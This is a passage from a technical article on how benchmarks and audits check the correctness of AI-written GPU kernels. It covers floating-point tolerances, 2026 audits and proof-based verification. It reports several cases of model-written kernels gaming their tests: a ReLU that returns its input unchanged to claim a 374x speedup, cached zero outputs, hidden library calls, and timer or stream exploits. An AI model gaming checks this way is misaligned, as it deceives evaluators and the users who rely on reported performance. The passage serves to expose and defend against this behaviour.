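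In a dot product of 4,096 terms with standard normal inputs, the absolute values of the products add up to about 2,600, but positive and negative products largely cancel, so the result is typically around 64 in magnitude. The last row of the table is an estimate for a kernel that adds the products one at a time.

| | Adding in FP32 | Adding in FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case error (factor nu / (1 − nu)) | 0.64 | no bound, because nu = 2 |
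| Error with the factor √n × u | 0.01 | 81 |
| Typical error | 0.00007 | 0.6 |

The typical error is far below even the √n figure because each rounding error is proportional to the running total, which stays small when the products cancel. In *Sharper Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis for Basic Linear Algebra Kernels*, Higham and Mary prove much smaller bounds for data with a mean at or near zero.

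Data that doesn't cancel can produce much larger errors. If a kernel adds 4,096 ones in FP16, one at a time, the total stops at 2,048. FP16 can't represent 2,049, so 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and the result is half what it should be. Good kernels with 16-bit inputs therefore usually keep the running total in FP32 and round only the final result. For an FP16 output between 64 and 128, that rounding changes the value by at most about 0.03.

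The worst-case bound is too loose to use as a tolerance. In FP32 it allows an error of 0.64, which is also the average size of a single product in this example. If a kernel left out one of the 4,096 products, more than half of its outputs would still be within the bound.

### Why no single number fits

KernelBench originally used a tolerance of 0.01 for every task. According to Agarwal and colleagues, it now uses 0.0001 for FP32 and 0.01 for the 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16 (which has a wider range than FP16 but only 8 binary digits of precision). *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* reports a tolerance of 0.00001 for Sakana AI's robust-kbench.

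*The FM Agent* (2025), which describes an AI agent that its developers tested on KernelBench's Level 3, tightened the tolerance to 0.0001 to reflect the demands of production. The paper mistakenly justifies this number as matching the precision of FP16. Between 1 and 2, neighbouring FP16 numbers are about 0.001 apart, so rounding a correct result to FP16 can change it by 0.0005. Shorter formats need even looser tolerances. A common 8-bit format keeps only four binary digits, and rounding to it can change a number by about 6 percent. The PyTorch forum thread *fp8 acceptable accuracy threshold* discusses an 8-bit test with a relative tolerance of 0.05 and an absolute one of 0.07.

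The next table shows what three of these settings allow for two correct values, if each number is used as both the absolute and the relative tolerance.

| Tolerance | Permitted error for a softmax output of 0.0000025 | Permitted error for a dot product of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 (4,000 times the value) | 0.65 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 (40 times the value) | 0.0065 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00001 (4 times the value) | 0.00065 |

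Even the strictest setting would accept a softmax kernel that returns only zeros. The middle setting would catch the kernel that worked in blocks of 1,024, whose outputs averaged about 0.001. Agarwal and colleagues checked 60 Level 1 tasks and found that an all-zero output passes on four with the 16-bit tolerance and on two with the FP32 tolerance.

The middle setting is also too strict for some correct kernels. KernelBench's large matrix task has dot products of 131,072 terms, and the sample solution that Ouyang and colleagues print adds them one at a time in FP32. By the same estimate as before, the solution's typical error is about 0.0023. The outputs are typically around 360, but in some entries the products cancel almost completely. An entry of 1 has a permitted error of only 0.0002, although its rounding error is about as large as any other entry's. Roughly one in 25 of the 65,536 entries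 would fail, and a single failure rejects the kernel. The kernel would pass with the original tolerance of 0.01.

A tolerance of 0.0001 can accept a softmax kernel that does nothing and reject a correct matrix multiplication. The relative part of the tolerance doesn't prevent this, because it depends on the size of the final result, whereas the rounding error depends on the size of the numbers the kernel added along the way.

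### What accepted kernels do inside a model

A tolerance should reflect how much error the kernel's users can accept. In *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested how kernels that pass KernelBench's current tolerances affect real models. Despite the title, they didn't vary the tolerance, so the study can't show how many kernels a stricter tolerance would reject or how the speedups would change.

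The researchers took 1,160 published kernels from CUDA-L1 and KernelBench's leaderboard, all of which had passed at a tolerance of 0.0001 in FP32 or 0.01 in a 16-bit format. They tested the kernels in 13 open models that answer questions, solve maths problems, classify images and text, or transcribe speech. In each test, they used one kernel to replace a single operation, such as a softmax, everywhere it occurred in the model. They then compared the model's final answers with those it gave before the change.

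In 55 percent of the 2,739 tests, at least one answer changed, and in 42 percent, at least one correct answer became wrong. Most effects were small. In the median test, 0.07 percent of the answers changed, and in 94.7 percent of tests, accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original. Accuracy fell by more than half a point in 121 tests and rose by more than half a point in 24.

The number format mattered a great deal. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the median share of changed answers was:

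| Model | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 2.4% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 1.9% | 14.1% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0% | 5.9% | 33.45% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0% | 3.2% | 20.0% |

A third of the answers changed, but the median change in accuracy for these models in BF16 was between −0.05 and −0.3 points. A language model writes its solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a tiny numerical difference that changes one token can lead to a different solution. Any change in rounding would probably have changed some of these answers, but the study has no control that replaces one trusted library kernel with another to measure how many.

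In the tests that changed up to 1 percent of the model's answers, 95.5 percent of the changes came from inputs where its two most likely answers had nearly equal probabilities. These made up 11.3 percent of all inputs.

In eleven tests, accuracy fell by more than 50 points. In the worst, one kernel cut Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU from 67.0 to 5.5 percent, far below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. In FP16, two of the three kernels tested for the same operation, the model's output layer, each caused a drop of 59.5 points. On 840 of the 1,000 questions, at least one answer option had a score that was infinite or not a number. The third kernel changed no answers.

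Rounding probably doesn't explain another group of large drops. Two kernels for a linear layer in ConvNeXT, an image classifier, each lowered its accuracy on one dataset by about 52 points in all three formats. The average change in the model's output scores was also almost the same in each format, about 0.80, although rounding errors should be tens of thousands of times smaller in FP32 than in BF16. A more likely cause is a bug that shows up on the model's inputs or shapes but not on the benchmark's, and a stricter tolerance on the benchmark's inputs might well have missed it. Wang and colleagues compared the source code and found that the two kernels assign rows and columns to threads differently from a third, harmless kernel, but they didn't establish why this matters.

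In a second experiment, the researchers kept the original kernels and added random noise to their outputs, up to a chosen size. For Gemma-4-12B on MMLU in FP16, noise of up to 0.01 after one of the model's normalization steps changed 73.6 percent of the answers and lowered accuracy by 47 points. The same noise in the output layer changed nothing. An error of 0.01 can therefore be harmless in one part of a model and severely damaging in another, and a benchmark that tests a kernel in isolation can't account for where someone will use it.

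Wang and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model on the noise experiments to predict which real kernels would change too many answers. It did fairly well, with F1 scores (which combine missed cases and false alarms) of 81 to 88 percent, but only on the models and operations it was trained on. For now, it is safer to test a new kernel by running it in the model that will use it before deployment.

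### Checks that need no tolerance

Some faults can be detected without choosing a tolerance. One example is Wafer's kernel with the claimed speedup of 104.89x. According to the company's own *Case Study* (2026), an AI agent had combined a linear layer, dropout (which randomly sets values to zero) and a softmax in one kernel for AMD's MI300X chip. The kernel kept a row of 16,384 numbers in the chip's fast shared memory. The row took up 65,536 bytes, exactly the limit, but the code also declared two small arrays that needed another 256 bytes. AMD's software launched the kernel anyway, and it returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds.

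Wafer's staff investigated because the speedup looked wrong, but the kernel passed their existing checks a second time. One of those checks ran each kernel several times to compare the running times but discarded the outputs. Wafer's repeat-run test uses the same input and random seed for every run, keeps the outputs, and requires them to match bit for bit. The test catches this kernel, and a newer version of AMD's software blocks it from launching.

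The repeat-run test also rejects some legitimate kernels. A fast way to compute a long sum is to have each group of threads add its partial sum to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order of the additions can vary between runs, so the rounding can too. Whether to allow this is partly a policy choice, since some users need reproducible results. An evaluator who allows it can require that runs differ by no more than normal rounding error. Wafer's garbage would probably still have failed that test.

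Many faults repeat exactly, and the test misses all of them. A kernel that omits a factor of 0.5, adds up only half of a column or returns a constant gives the same wrong answer every time. The test can also miss rare faults. If threads interfere with one another in 10 percent of runs and always cause the same error, two runs differ only 18 percent of the time, and ten runs show a difference about 65 percent of the time.

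For some operations, the harness can require an exact match with the reference. Transposing a matrix, looking up table entries and taking a maximum involve no rounding, so a correct kernel has to match exactly. Matrix multiplication can be tested the same way if the inputs are small whole numbers. Higham and Mary note that computers add and multiply whole numbers without error as long as the numbers don't get too large. If every input is a whole number from −3 to 3, a dot product of 4,096 terms can't exceed 36,864. FP32 can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, so a kernel that adds in FP32 gets the exact total in any order. A missing term or a wrong index then changes an output by at least 1, unless the affected products cancel. This test doesn't work for operations with exponentials or most divisions, and it can't reveal poor precision, so the harness still needs ordinary inputs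 and a tolerance.

Agarwal and colleagues also check whether a kernel's output has the known properties of the operation. Each row of a softmax must add up to 1 (within rounding), but the rows of their block-by-block kernel added up to 384. Their claim that a kernel can't satisfy such a property by accident is too optimistic, because a kernel that returned 1/393,216 for every entry in a row of 393,216 would have the right row sums without reading its input.

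### Building a tolerance from measured errors

A better tolerance starts with a more precise reference, like the FP64 one in Sarkar's tests with planted errors. For a dot product of 4,096 terms, the FP64 reference's typical error is around 10^−13. Sarkar rounded the reference results to the kernel's format before the comparison. The kernel and the reference must start from the same inputs, already rounded to the tested format. Otherwise, the kernel's measured error will include rounding that happened before it ran.

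The harness can then use a trusted kernel's error to set the tolerance. It runs PyTorch's ordinary version in the tested format, measures that version's error against the FP64 result, and allows the new kernel a small multiple of that error. PyTorch's developers do this in their own benchmarks. PyTorch's *Allow higher fp16 tolerance for phlippe_resnet on CUDA 12.8* documents a case where the multiple was 3, but the new version's error was 0.00144, four times the old version's 0.00036. The developers raised the tolerance for that model. This may have been right, but if developers raise a tolerance whenever a test fails, without finding out why, the test soon stops being useful.

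Suppose the task is to multiply two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of standard normal numbers in FP16. A trusted kernel that adds in FP32 and rounds once at the end has a root-mean-square error of about 0.013. A tolerance of three times that error is about 0.04. A kernel that adds everything in FP16 has an error of about 0.6 and fails.

The harness should also compare the largest errors, because an average can hide a single bad entry. If one of the 16.8 million entries is wrong by 64, the root-mean-square error rises only from 0.013 to about 0.02, and the kernel passes. The trusted kernel's largest error is about 0.125, which gives a limit of 0.375, far below the bad entry's error. Both limits also need a small minimum, because the trusted kernel may have no error on some inputs.

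The evaluator has to decide which number formats the task allows before choosing the trusted kernel. In PyTorch's test, the shorter TF32 format had about 50 times the error of full FP32, so every TF32 kernel would fail a tolerance based on an FP32 kernel's error. If the task permits TF32, the trusted kernel should use it too.

Evaluators can also work out the limits in advance, one for each operation and format. Sarkar (2026), in *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, recorded the largest error in each test of a correct kernel, took the value that 95 percent of the tests stayed below, and multiplied it by 1.5. The new absolute tolerances were much stricter than his hand-picked ones:

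| Operation | Hand-picked | Measured | Times stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, FP16 | 0.05 | 0.0000229 | 2,184 |
| Softmax, FP16 | 0.02 | 0.0000229 | 874 |
| Matrix multiplication, FP32 | 0.05 | 0.000916 | 55 |
| Layer normalization, FP32 | 0.0001 | 0.0000136 | 7 |

With these limits, the share of tests that exposed a faulty kernel rose from 73.2 to 82.4 percent. Most of the gain came from softmax kernels with errors at the end of a row. For one of them, the share rose from 28 to 66 percent in FP16 but stayed at 61 percent in FP32. However, 20 of 1,882 tests of correct kernels (1.1 percent) failed, compared with none before. A harness that runs five tests per kernel and rejects a kernel after any failure would reject about 5 percent of correct kernels if the failures were independent. Sarkar also measured the false alarms on the same runs he used to set the limits, so the rate on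 new runs could be higher.

These limits depend on how large the outputs were in his tests. Without the safety factor of 1.5, the FP16 attention limit is 0.0000153, which is the gap between neighbouring FP16 numbers around 0.02. Between 1 and 2 the gap is about 0.001, more than 40 times the limit even with the safety factor. If the outputs were that large, a kernel would fail whenever it rounded to the number next to the reference's. Sarkar acknowledges that a limit that grows with the output would be better.

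Agarwal and colleagues set their error limits relative to the whole output. The square root of the sum of squared errors must be below 2 percent of the same measure for the correct output, and the largest single error must be below 5 percent of the largest correct value. Either rule alone rejects both of their bad softmax kernels, however small the outputs are. But if the correct output is [1000, 1, 1], a kernel that returns [1000, 0, 0] passes both rules, because the 1000 makes both limits far larger than the errors. When rows or channels differ widely in size, the harness should set limits for each one separately.

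For matrix multiplication, a checker can even scale the tolerance separately for each entry. Multiplying the two matrices after taking absolute values gives, for every entry, the sum |a_1 b_1| + … + |a_n b_n| from the error bound. An entry whose products nearly cancel then gets as much tolerance as its neighbours, which solves the problem with the large matrix task. The scale should come from the inputs or the reference, since there is no reason to let a submission influence its own tolerance. KernelBench's relative tolerance grows with the submitted kernel's output, as the formula in Wang and colleagues' paper shows, though this makes little difference at 1 percent.

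Infinity and NaN need separate rules because subtracting them doesn't give a usable error. The harness should check that both outputs have NaN in the same places, and infinities in the same places with the same sign. Before comparing them, it has to round the FP64 reference to the kernel's format. The largest finite FP16 number is 65,504, so if the exact result is 70,000, infinity is the correct FP16 output. After this check, the harness can apply the tolerance to the remaining numbers.

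Comparing NaN with a number using > or ≤ always gives false, so a harness that rejects a kernel if "error > limit" will accept one whose error is NaN. Requiring "error ≤ limit" for acceptance prevents this.

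## 2026 audits of kernels that had already been accepted

By 2026, thousands of published kernels had passed tests with few inputs and loose tolerances. In the second half of the year, researchers rechecked some of these kernels to find out how many were faulty. Their figures range from under 1 percent to over 90 percent, mainly because they counted different things as faults.

### Twelve tests on 2,638 kernels

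Shah and Shrestha ran the largest of these audits in August 2026 (*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*). They turned Veit's proposal for kernel contracts into twelve automatic tests and applied them to kernels in the training data from *Dr. Kernel*, the project behind KernelGYM. GPT-5 had written each kernel in Triton over five rounds, receiving error messages and running times from KernelGYM after each round.

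KernelGYM compares a kernel's output with the reference on several random inputs and times the kernel only if they match. The dataset doesn't show which kernels were correct, so Shah and Shrestha counted a kernel as accepted if it had a recorded speedup. They began with 3,134 kernels for seven types of operation, such as matrix multiplication, softmax and normalization. They kept 2,638 after removing those without a recorded speedup, those whose inputs the tests couldn't vary, and those that failed because of the compiler or the test setup.

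Two of the twelve tests, for gradients and for the chip's resource limits, did not apply to these kernels. The other ten gave these results:

| Requirement | Kernels that failed | Share of kernels tested |
|---|---|---|
| NaN and infinity appear where the reference has them | 868 | 34.2% |
| Correct values on varied inputs, including very large and very small ones | 608 | 23.6% |
| Correct on other shapes | 420 | 18.1% |
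| FP32 running total when the inputs are FP16 | 352 | 13.8% |
| Rounding error of a sum within a calculated limit | 351 | 13.7% |
| Correct in FP16 and BF16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Same treatment of numbers too small for FP32's normal range | 238 | 9.3% |
| Correct on a sum designed to expose a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| Identical output in five runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |

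At least one violation was found in 62.1 percent of the kernels. Shah and Shrestha put more weight on the 39.5 percent that had faults which would count as violations at any tolerance. These kernels mishandle NaN or infinity, give varying results, reuse their output memory between calls, cause a CUDA error, or don't run.

### What the failures look like

The most common fault is mishandling NaN, which an ordinary line of code can cause. PyTorch's ReLU returns NaN when its input is NaN, but a kernel that computes `x > 0 ? x : 0` returns 0 because `NaN > 0` is false. The two give the same results on finite inputs.

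Wrong values on finite inputs are harder to excuse. One RMSNorm kernel returned NaN for an input of one million, although it had passed the standard test at a tolerance of 0.01 and at a stricter one.

Shape failures occur when a kernel relies on the size it was written for, like GPT-5.5's kernel that ignores every channel after the 64th.

The precision tests check for kernels that keep a running total in FP16 when the inputs are FP16. In Shah and Shrestha's calibration, the error of such a total reached 3.5 percent at 2,048 terms, above the test's 2 percent limit.

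Other kernels gave varying results on the same input, as Wafer's broken kernel did. A matrix multiplication kernel with a recorded speedup of 4.04x had a related problem. It returned the same block of memory on every call, so a second call overwrote the first result.

### Which failures would affect a user

Most of the kernels in the 39.5 percent figure failed only the test for NaN and infinity. Without that test, the figure falls to 8.7 percent, or 229 kernels. Of these, 126 gave varying results, 25 reused output memory, 16 caused a CUDA error and 62 didn't run. Like Wafer's repeat-run test, the test for varying results rejects kernels whose results differ only by harmless rounding. Excluding those 126 kernels as well leaves 103, or 3.9 percent. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge that some of the 62 kernels that didn't run may have failed because of the compiler.

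A user whose model handles only finite numbers would never notice that a kernel mishandles NaN, but many language models use minus infinity to hide positions in attention, and NaN is often the first sign that a training run has gone wrong. Shah and Shrestha's own kernels produced NaN twice during development, once around step 250 of a training run, and they noticed both bugs because the NaN reached the output. A kernel that turned NaN into 0 would have let the training continue with bad numbers. The test is therefore important for training, but less so for a tested model that only answers queries.

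Failures on new shapes matter if the batch size or the length of the text changes. A kernel fails this test whether it stops with an error on an unfamiliar shape or returns wrong numbers, though the error is much safer. Veit's contracts require an error for any shape the kernel doesn't claim to support. Shah and Shrestha instead treat every kernel as a full replacement for the PyTorch code, which is stricter than KernelBench's aim of fast kernels for one shape.

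The 608 kernels with wrong values on finite inputs probably matter most to ordinary users, but that count includes failures on extreme inputs, such as numbers around a million or a millionth. When Shah and Shrestha reran KernelBench's original test, which uses ordinary random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, it rejected only 166 of the 2,638 kernels, so at least 442 of the 608 must have passed it.

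### The four defences

Shah and Shrestha anticipate the objection that their tests are simply too strict, and offer four pieces of evidence against it.

Shah and Shrestha first ran seven of their own kernels through the same tests, and all seven passed. This is weak evidence that the tests are fair, because the researchers had used six of the seven to set the numerical limits, and the shape test applied to only one. Trusted kernels from other developers would have made a better control. The tests did find a missing input check in one of the seven. Shah and Shrestha added the check to both the kernel and its reference, after which the shape test no longer applied to that kernel.

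Next, they added errors of known size to correct outputs to see where each numerical test starts to fail. For the test on varied inputs, a correct kernel's relative error was about 0.0000003, the limit was 0.00004, and the smallest error they considered a real fault was 0.0024. The wide gap between the correct kernel's error and the limit is good evidence that this limit doesn't reject normal rounding. The test with a difficult order of addition had a much smaller margin, since the smallest real fault was only 1.2 times the limit.

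They also ran their copy of KernelBench's correctness test and the original code on 1,030 kernels, and the two agreed on 98.5 percent. This confirms that their copy represents the standard test accurately, but it doesn't show whether their own twelve tests are fair.

Their most informative check was a manual review of 31 kernels that passed KernelBench's test but failed theirs. They judged 16 broken outright, 8 wrong only under a strict tolerance, and 7 out of scope. Their main filters had excluded only one of the 31, so some kernels they consider out of scope are apparently still in the published totals. They sampled each type of failure separately, so these shares can't simply be applied to all the disputed kernels.

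KernelBench's test accepts 1,487 kernels that the new tests reject, and rejects only 14 that the new tests accept. If one test is stricter than another in every respect, it rejects everything the other rejects and more, so all the disagreement goes one way. The lopsided count is therefore what we would expect from a stricter test, whether or not its extra demands are reasonable. Shah and Shrestha wrongly argue that a merely stricter checker would disagree in both directions.

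With KernelBench's newer FP32 tolerance of 0.0001, 1,263 kernels still passed KernelBench's test and failed the new ones. Most of the disagreement between the tests is therefore about which properties to test, so tightening the tolerance, the remedy discussed in the previous section, would resolve only a small part of it.

### How representative the kernels are

The 2,638 kernels are a poor sample of what AI systems could write in late 2026. They all come from GPT-5, an older model than the GPT-5.5 that Zhang and colleagues tested for KernelBench-Verified. They are training examples for a smaller model rather than a leading system's best results, and they exclude simple operations that process each number separately. The rate of faults that count as errors at any tolerance varied by operation, from 59.1 percent for reductions (sums, means and maxima) to 26.2 percent for softmax.

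Results on kernels from Sakana AI's February 2025 release were very different. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 that the company's own harness had marked as correct. All failed at least one test, but mostly because they were written only for FP32. Without the precision tests, 43 kernels (20.2 percent) failed, 37 of them on new shapes. Only one of the 213 gave wrong values on varied inputs. The 213 were the first suitable kernels in the archive's Level 1 section, not a random sample, so the low figure may not hold for the rest.

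The audit is good evidence that testing with a few random inputs leaves many properties unchecked, but much weaker evidence about how often a current system makes each mistake. Newer models would need their own audit.

### How six validators handled library calls

A validator is the part of a harness that accepts or rejects a kernel. *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six validators in November on 716 records of kernels and their references. These included 241 from CUDA-L1 (the work of a different team), 229 from Sakana AI's release, and 60 programs that the KernelAudit team wrote to call NVIDIA's libraries instead of doing the work themselves.

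The audit checks whether each submission's output is correct, whether its own kernel does the main work, and whether the measured time covers that work. To detect reliance on a PyTorch operation, it replaces the operation's result with random noise and runs the program again. If any part of the final output changes by more than 0.1 percent, the submission depends on that operation. The audit also compares the executed GPU code against a list of 23,666 kernel names from NVIDIA's libraries, because a submission can call those libraries without going through PyTorch.

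Of the records, 172 passed the audit, 397 failed and 147 were inconclusive. Excluding inconclusive results, the share of accepted kernels that failed ranged from 52 to 67 percent, depending on which validator had accepted them.

Most of these failures were for library use. Among the accepted CUDA-L1 and Sakana AI kernels, 52 to 68 percent used library code for work that the audit required them to do themselves, while only 4 to 10 percent gave wrong outputs. The team made the library rule for this study, and neither KernelBench nor CUDA-L1's prompt had a general ban on libraries. Only two of CUDA-L1's 150 decided kernels passed, mainly because the kernels rarely did the main computation in their own code.

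The team also had two people review 120 of the submissions without seeing the audit's results. Their rules allowed library calls that a submission openly declared. The reviewers judged that the validators had wrongly accepted 44 to 52 percent of the CUDA-L1 and Sakana AI kernels, compared with 56 to 71 percent according to the audit. The reviewers disagreed with each other about library use in one case out of five. In one handwritten program, NVIDIA's library took up 99.6 percent of the GPU time. The audit failed the program, but both reviewers passed it because its description said that the matrix multiplications were unchanged.

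The validators missed very different numbers of the submissions that the audit had failed:

| Validator | FP32 tolerance | Check for library use | Missed in CUDA-L1 (of 148) | Missed in Sakana AI's release (of 120) | Missed among test programs (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-Agent | 0.01 | blocks PyTorch functions during the run | 23 | 97 | 55 |
| KernelBench | 0.0001 | none | 117 | 86 | 56 |
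| KernelGYM | 0.01 | none in the version tested | 136 | 97 | 56 |
| robust-kbench | 0.00001 | none | 110 | 83 | 39 |
| DeepReinforce | 0.01 | none | 75 | 98 | 56 |
| MusaCoder | 0.01 | searches the source code | 39 | 98 | 1 |

CUDA-Agent and MusaCoder both train models to write kernels. MusaCoder's text search caught nearly all the test programs, which use the kind of call it looks for, but missed 98 of the Sakana AI kernels. Robust-kbench has the strictest tolerance but still missed 193 kernels in the two main collections. A strict tolerance can't expose a library call that returns the correct answer.

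These figures apply only to the versions the team tested. The team rebuilt the DeepReinforce and MusaCoder validators from published descriptions, and its version of KernelGYM left out KernelGYM's own check for kernels that never run. A low count can also mean that a validator couldn't run some kernels, because the team counted those as rejections.

Each validator also wrongly rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 kernels that passed the audit, or 5 to 12 percent. When this happens during training, good kernels receive no reward.

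*KernelAudit* also reports faults that its audit missed. The output tests caught ten of twelve planted output faults. They missed a kernel that returned an old stored result and one that worked for only one shape, though the check for library use flagged both. The audit caught two attempts to tamper with the timer but missed work hidden in a second stream. Its finding of no timing violations in the 716 records is therefore little evidence that none of them used CUDA-L1's old stream exploit.

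Repeating a call can reveal a fault that testing with new inputs does not. One kernel for an exponential followed by a square root was correct on its first call but wrong on its second and third, with three quarters of its output outside the tolerance. It passed the audit's 15 other output tests. A harness that creates a fresh copy of the program for every input would miss this fault, but a real model calls the same copy repeatedly.

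In another experiment, the team used the validators to choose one of five candidate kernels for each of 232 tasks. The existing validators accepted a candidate for 40 to 91 percent of the tasks, but human reviewers judged 15 to 41 percent of the chosen kernels unsafe. Under its stricter rules, the audit accepted a candidate for only 27 percent of the tasks. Of the 62 kernels it chose, one was unsafe and one had no human label. Much of the lost coverage came from candidates the audit lacked enough evidence to judge, so better tooling might recover some of it without lowering the standard.

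### Planted faults

Another way to measure a test is to break working kernels on purpose and count how many of the broken versions it catches. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) made 1,646 small changes to 90 CUDA kernels that earlier tests had accepted. A typical change replaced a plus with a minus, altered a loop's boundary, used the wrong thread number, or removed a command that makes threads wait for each other.

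The team compared each changed kernel with the reference on five random inputs, with a tolerance of 0.01. This caught 539 of the changes. A longer search with other inputs found another 77 that changed the kernel's behaviour, so the five inputs missed 12.5 percent of the 616 confirmed faults.

The true miss rate could be much higher, reaching 49 percent if another 450 changes were all real faults. The search found no input that exposed a difference for these changes, but the team couldn't prove them harmless. The remaining changes either had no effect on the test or were unusable, mostly because the original kernel had already failed its own comparison.

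The five inputs missed about one in nine confirmed faults in how threads divide the work, but 10 of the 23 in numerical safeguards, such as the subtraction that keeps softmax from overflowing. Twenty-three is a small sample, but the difference makes sense because a wrong thread number usually makes the output wrong for any input, while a missing safeguard often matters only for unusual values. Inputs with chosen patterns or sizes exposed 69 of the 77 missed faults, and additional ordinary random inputs exposed only five.

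*Measuring the Checker* (2026) independently applied the same method to kernel benchmarks in September, using 124 rules for planting faults. Benchmark developers can use its release, KernelBench-M, to measure how many faults a new test catches before they adopt it. The paper's measurements took about 30 hours on one H100, so such measurements are affordable.

### What extra tests recovered

KernelMutate also tested 838 released kernels from CUDA-L1, Sakana AI and a collection of KernelBench samples. A test with five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.0001 accepted 548 kernels, rejected 177 and was inconclusive for 113. Using 32 random inputs increased rejections only to 179, while using 32 inputs that focused on zeros, extreme sizes and boundary elements increased them to 309.

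Of the 548 accepted kernels, 498 (91 percent) failed at least once in a full suite of up to 32 calls, which also included 16-bit formats. Only 136 kernels (24.8 percent) failed in FP32, the format of KernelBench's tasks. The other 362 failed only in 16-bit formats, and 359 of these couldn't run on 16-bit inputs. A kernel written for FP32 that can't run on FP16 inputs has a limitation, but its published FP32 result may still be correct.

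The 136 FP32 failures also vary in importance. CUDA-L1's kernel for the ReLU task writes its result over the input, which the reference leaves unchanged. The standard inputs are never negative, so the overwriting has no visible effect on them. With other inputs, the kernel altered half of the 1.6 billion values, which would harm any program that needs the original values later. Another CUDA-L1 kernel had errors above the tolerance in only 403 of 277 million outputs, and the largest error was about 0.0002.

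Some of the 136 may be false alarms. The full suite flagged seven of 16 kernels that another researcher had labelled correct, all on inputs close to overflow, and the team couldn't determine whether those errors were serious. Simpler tests flagged none of the 16 and still caught all ten planted bugs in that collection.

The team also used the planted faults to choose tests for each kernel based on patterns in its code. The chosen tests flagged the same 692 of the 838 kernels as the full suite, counting both FP32 and 16-bit problems, in 48 GPU-hours instead of 65. But simply combining boundary values with 16-bit inputs also flagged those 692, so using the planted faults saved time but didn't find any more bad kernels.

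These output tests can't find a bug in code that doesn't run. One submission for the image model MobileNetV1 contained a CUDA function but computed everything with PyTorch, and it passed all 24 tests. When the team connected the CUDA function, its output had three dimensions instead of four, and the next layer stopped with an error.

### Bugs and exploits in the same count

A failure count doesn't separate ordinary bugs from exploits, and the audits don't assess intent. A more practical test is whether the fault improves the kernel's score. A ReLU kernel that turns NaN into 0 gains essentially no speed from this, so the fault is almost certainly an ordinary bug. But GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel got its whole 374x speedup from returning its input unchanged.

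Programmers make similar mistakes without any benchmark to exploit. *LARK* (2026) describes an example from llm.c, an open-source project for training language models. Threads in one of its softmax kernels can access the same memory in an unsafe order. The kernel later discards the affected value, so its output is still correct and no output test can detect the problem.

Other cases fall in between, such as the matrix multiplication kernel that reuses its output memory. Shah and Shrestha attribute its 4.04x speedup to not allocating a new block. Reusing memory is a common and legitimate optimization when the caller knows about it, so the model may have intended an optimization and overlooked the danger. The speedup is misleading whatever the model intended.

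A single submission can contain both an exploit and a bug. Level 2 task 80 is one of the KernelBench tasks whose correct output is always zero, and CUDA-L1's program exploits this by storing the zeros once and returning them on later calls. The program also has a bug that can make a second copy of it return nothing instead of zeros.

### What the audits mean for published speedups

These audits cast doubt on published success rates, because a kernel counts as a success only if it is correct. If a system beats PyTorch on 40 percent of tasks but a quarter of those kernels fail a stricter FP32 test, its corrected success rate is 30 percent. A developer can't apply the 24.8 percent from KernelMutate directly to another system's results, because the kernels differ and faulty ones may be more common among the fastest.

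The effect on the speedups is harder to estimate. Making a ReLU kernel handle NaN correctly should take almost no extra time, since the kernel spends most of its time moving data. Repairing a kernel that adds up only half of each column may slow it considerably. On KernelBench-Hard, leaving out the required Kahan compensation made some agents' code about twice as fast, so putting it back would probably erase that gain. The audits count failures of all these kinds but don't measure how fast the kernels would be after repair.

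The KernelAudit team did time some of the original kernels again, on an NVIDIA A800. It first timed each reference against itself and discarded the result if the two measurements differed too much. This removed 394 of 577 records, most of them with very short running times. For the remaining kernels with a published speedup, the medians were:

| Kernels | Number timed | Published median | New median | Passed the audit |
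|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA-L1 | 64 | 1.41x | 1.13x | 0 |
| Sakana AI | 68 | 1.14x | 1.05x | 22 |

The drop doesn't prove that the published figures were wrong, because the hardware and software differed and the inputs didn't always match. It also doesn't show that faulty kernels were fast because of their faults. The median speedup of the 22 Sakana AI kernels that passed the audit rose from 1.15x to 1.51x, but this group is small and had been selected twice.

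Measuring how much of a speedup depends on a fault requires repairing the kernel, checking it again, and timing both versions on the same chip against the same baseline. A kernel that drops from 2x to 1.9x after the repair had a good optimization with a bug in it, while one that drops to 0.9x got its speedup from the fault.

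## Proving a kernel correct instead of testing it

A proof can show that a kernel gives the specified result on every input that meets stated conditions, whereas an audit checks only the inputs it tests, however many are added. A program called a proof checker, such as Lean, verifies every step of the proof. In 2025 and 2026, several research teams applied this approach to AI-written kernels.

### What a proof covers

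For the task of doubling four numbers, the statement to prove might be that, for any four numbers in the input block and any contents in the rest of the GPU's memory, the kernel finishes without an error and leaves the doubled numbers in the output block.

The part about memory rules out the exploit of February 2025. A kernel that writes nothing or computes only part of the output can't be proved correct, because the statement is false when the output block starts with zeros instead of the reference's leftover answer. *LARK*, a system in which AI agents write proofs in Lean, requires every proof to hold for any initial content of the memory outside the inputs.

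A proof can also cover every order in which the threads might run. The *LARK* paper gives the example of a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines that is missing one barrier, the command that makes threads wait for each other. Without it, one thread may overwrite data that another is still reading. NVIDIA doesn't guarantee that the reads finish first, but on a particular GPU they may always do so, and the kernel can then pass every test. The proof still fails because two threads use the same memory cell with no barrier in between.

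### Kernels written in Kuiper

In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) had AI agents write kernels in Kuiper, a GPU language in which a program contains its own proof. Kuiper extends F*, a language for verified programs. Once the checker accepts a program, a translator turns it into ordinary CUDA.

In their example of a matrix multiplication, C = A × B, each thread computes one entry of C. Alongside the code, the author of the kernel writes:

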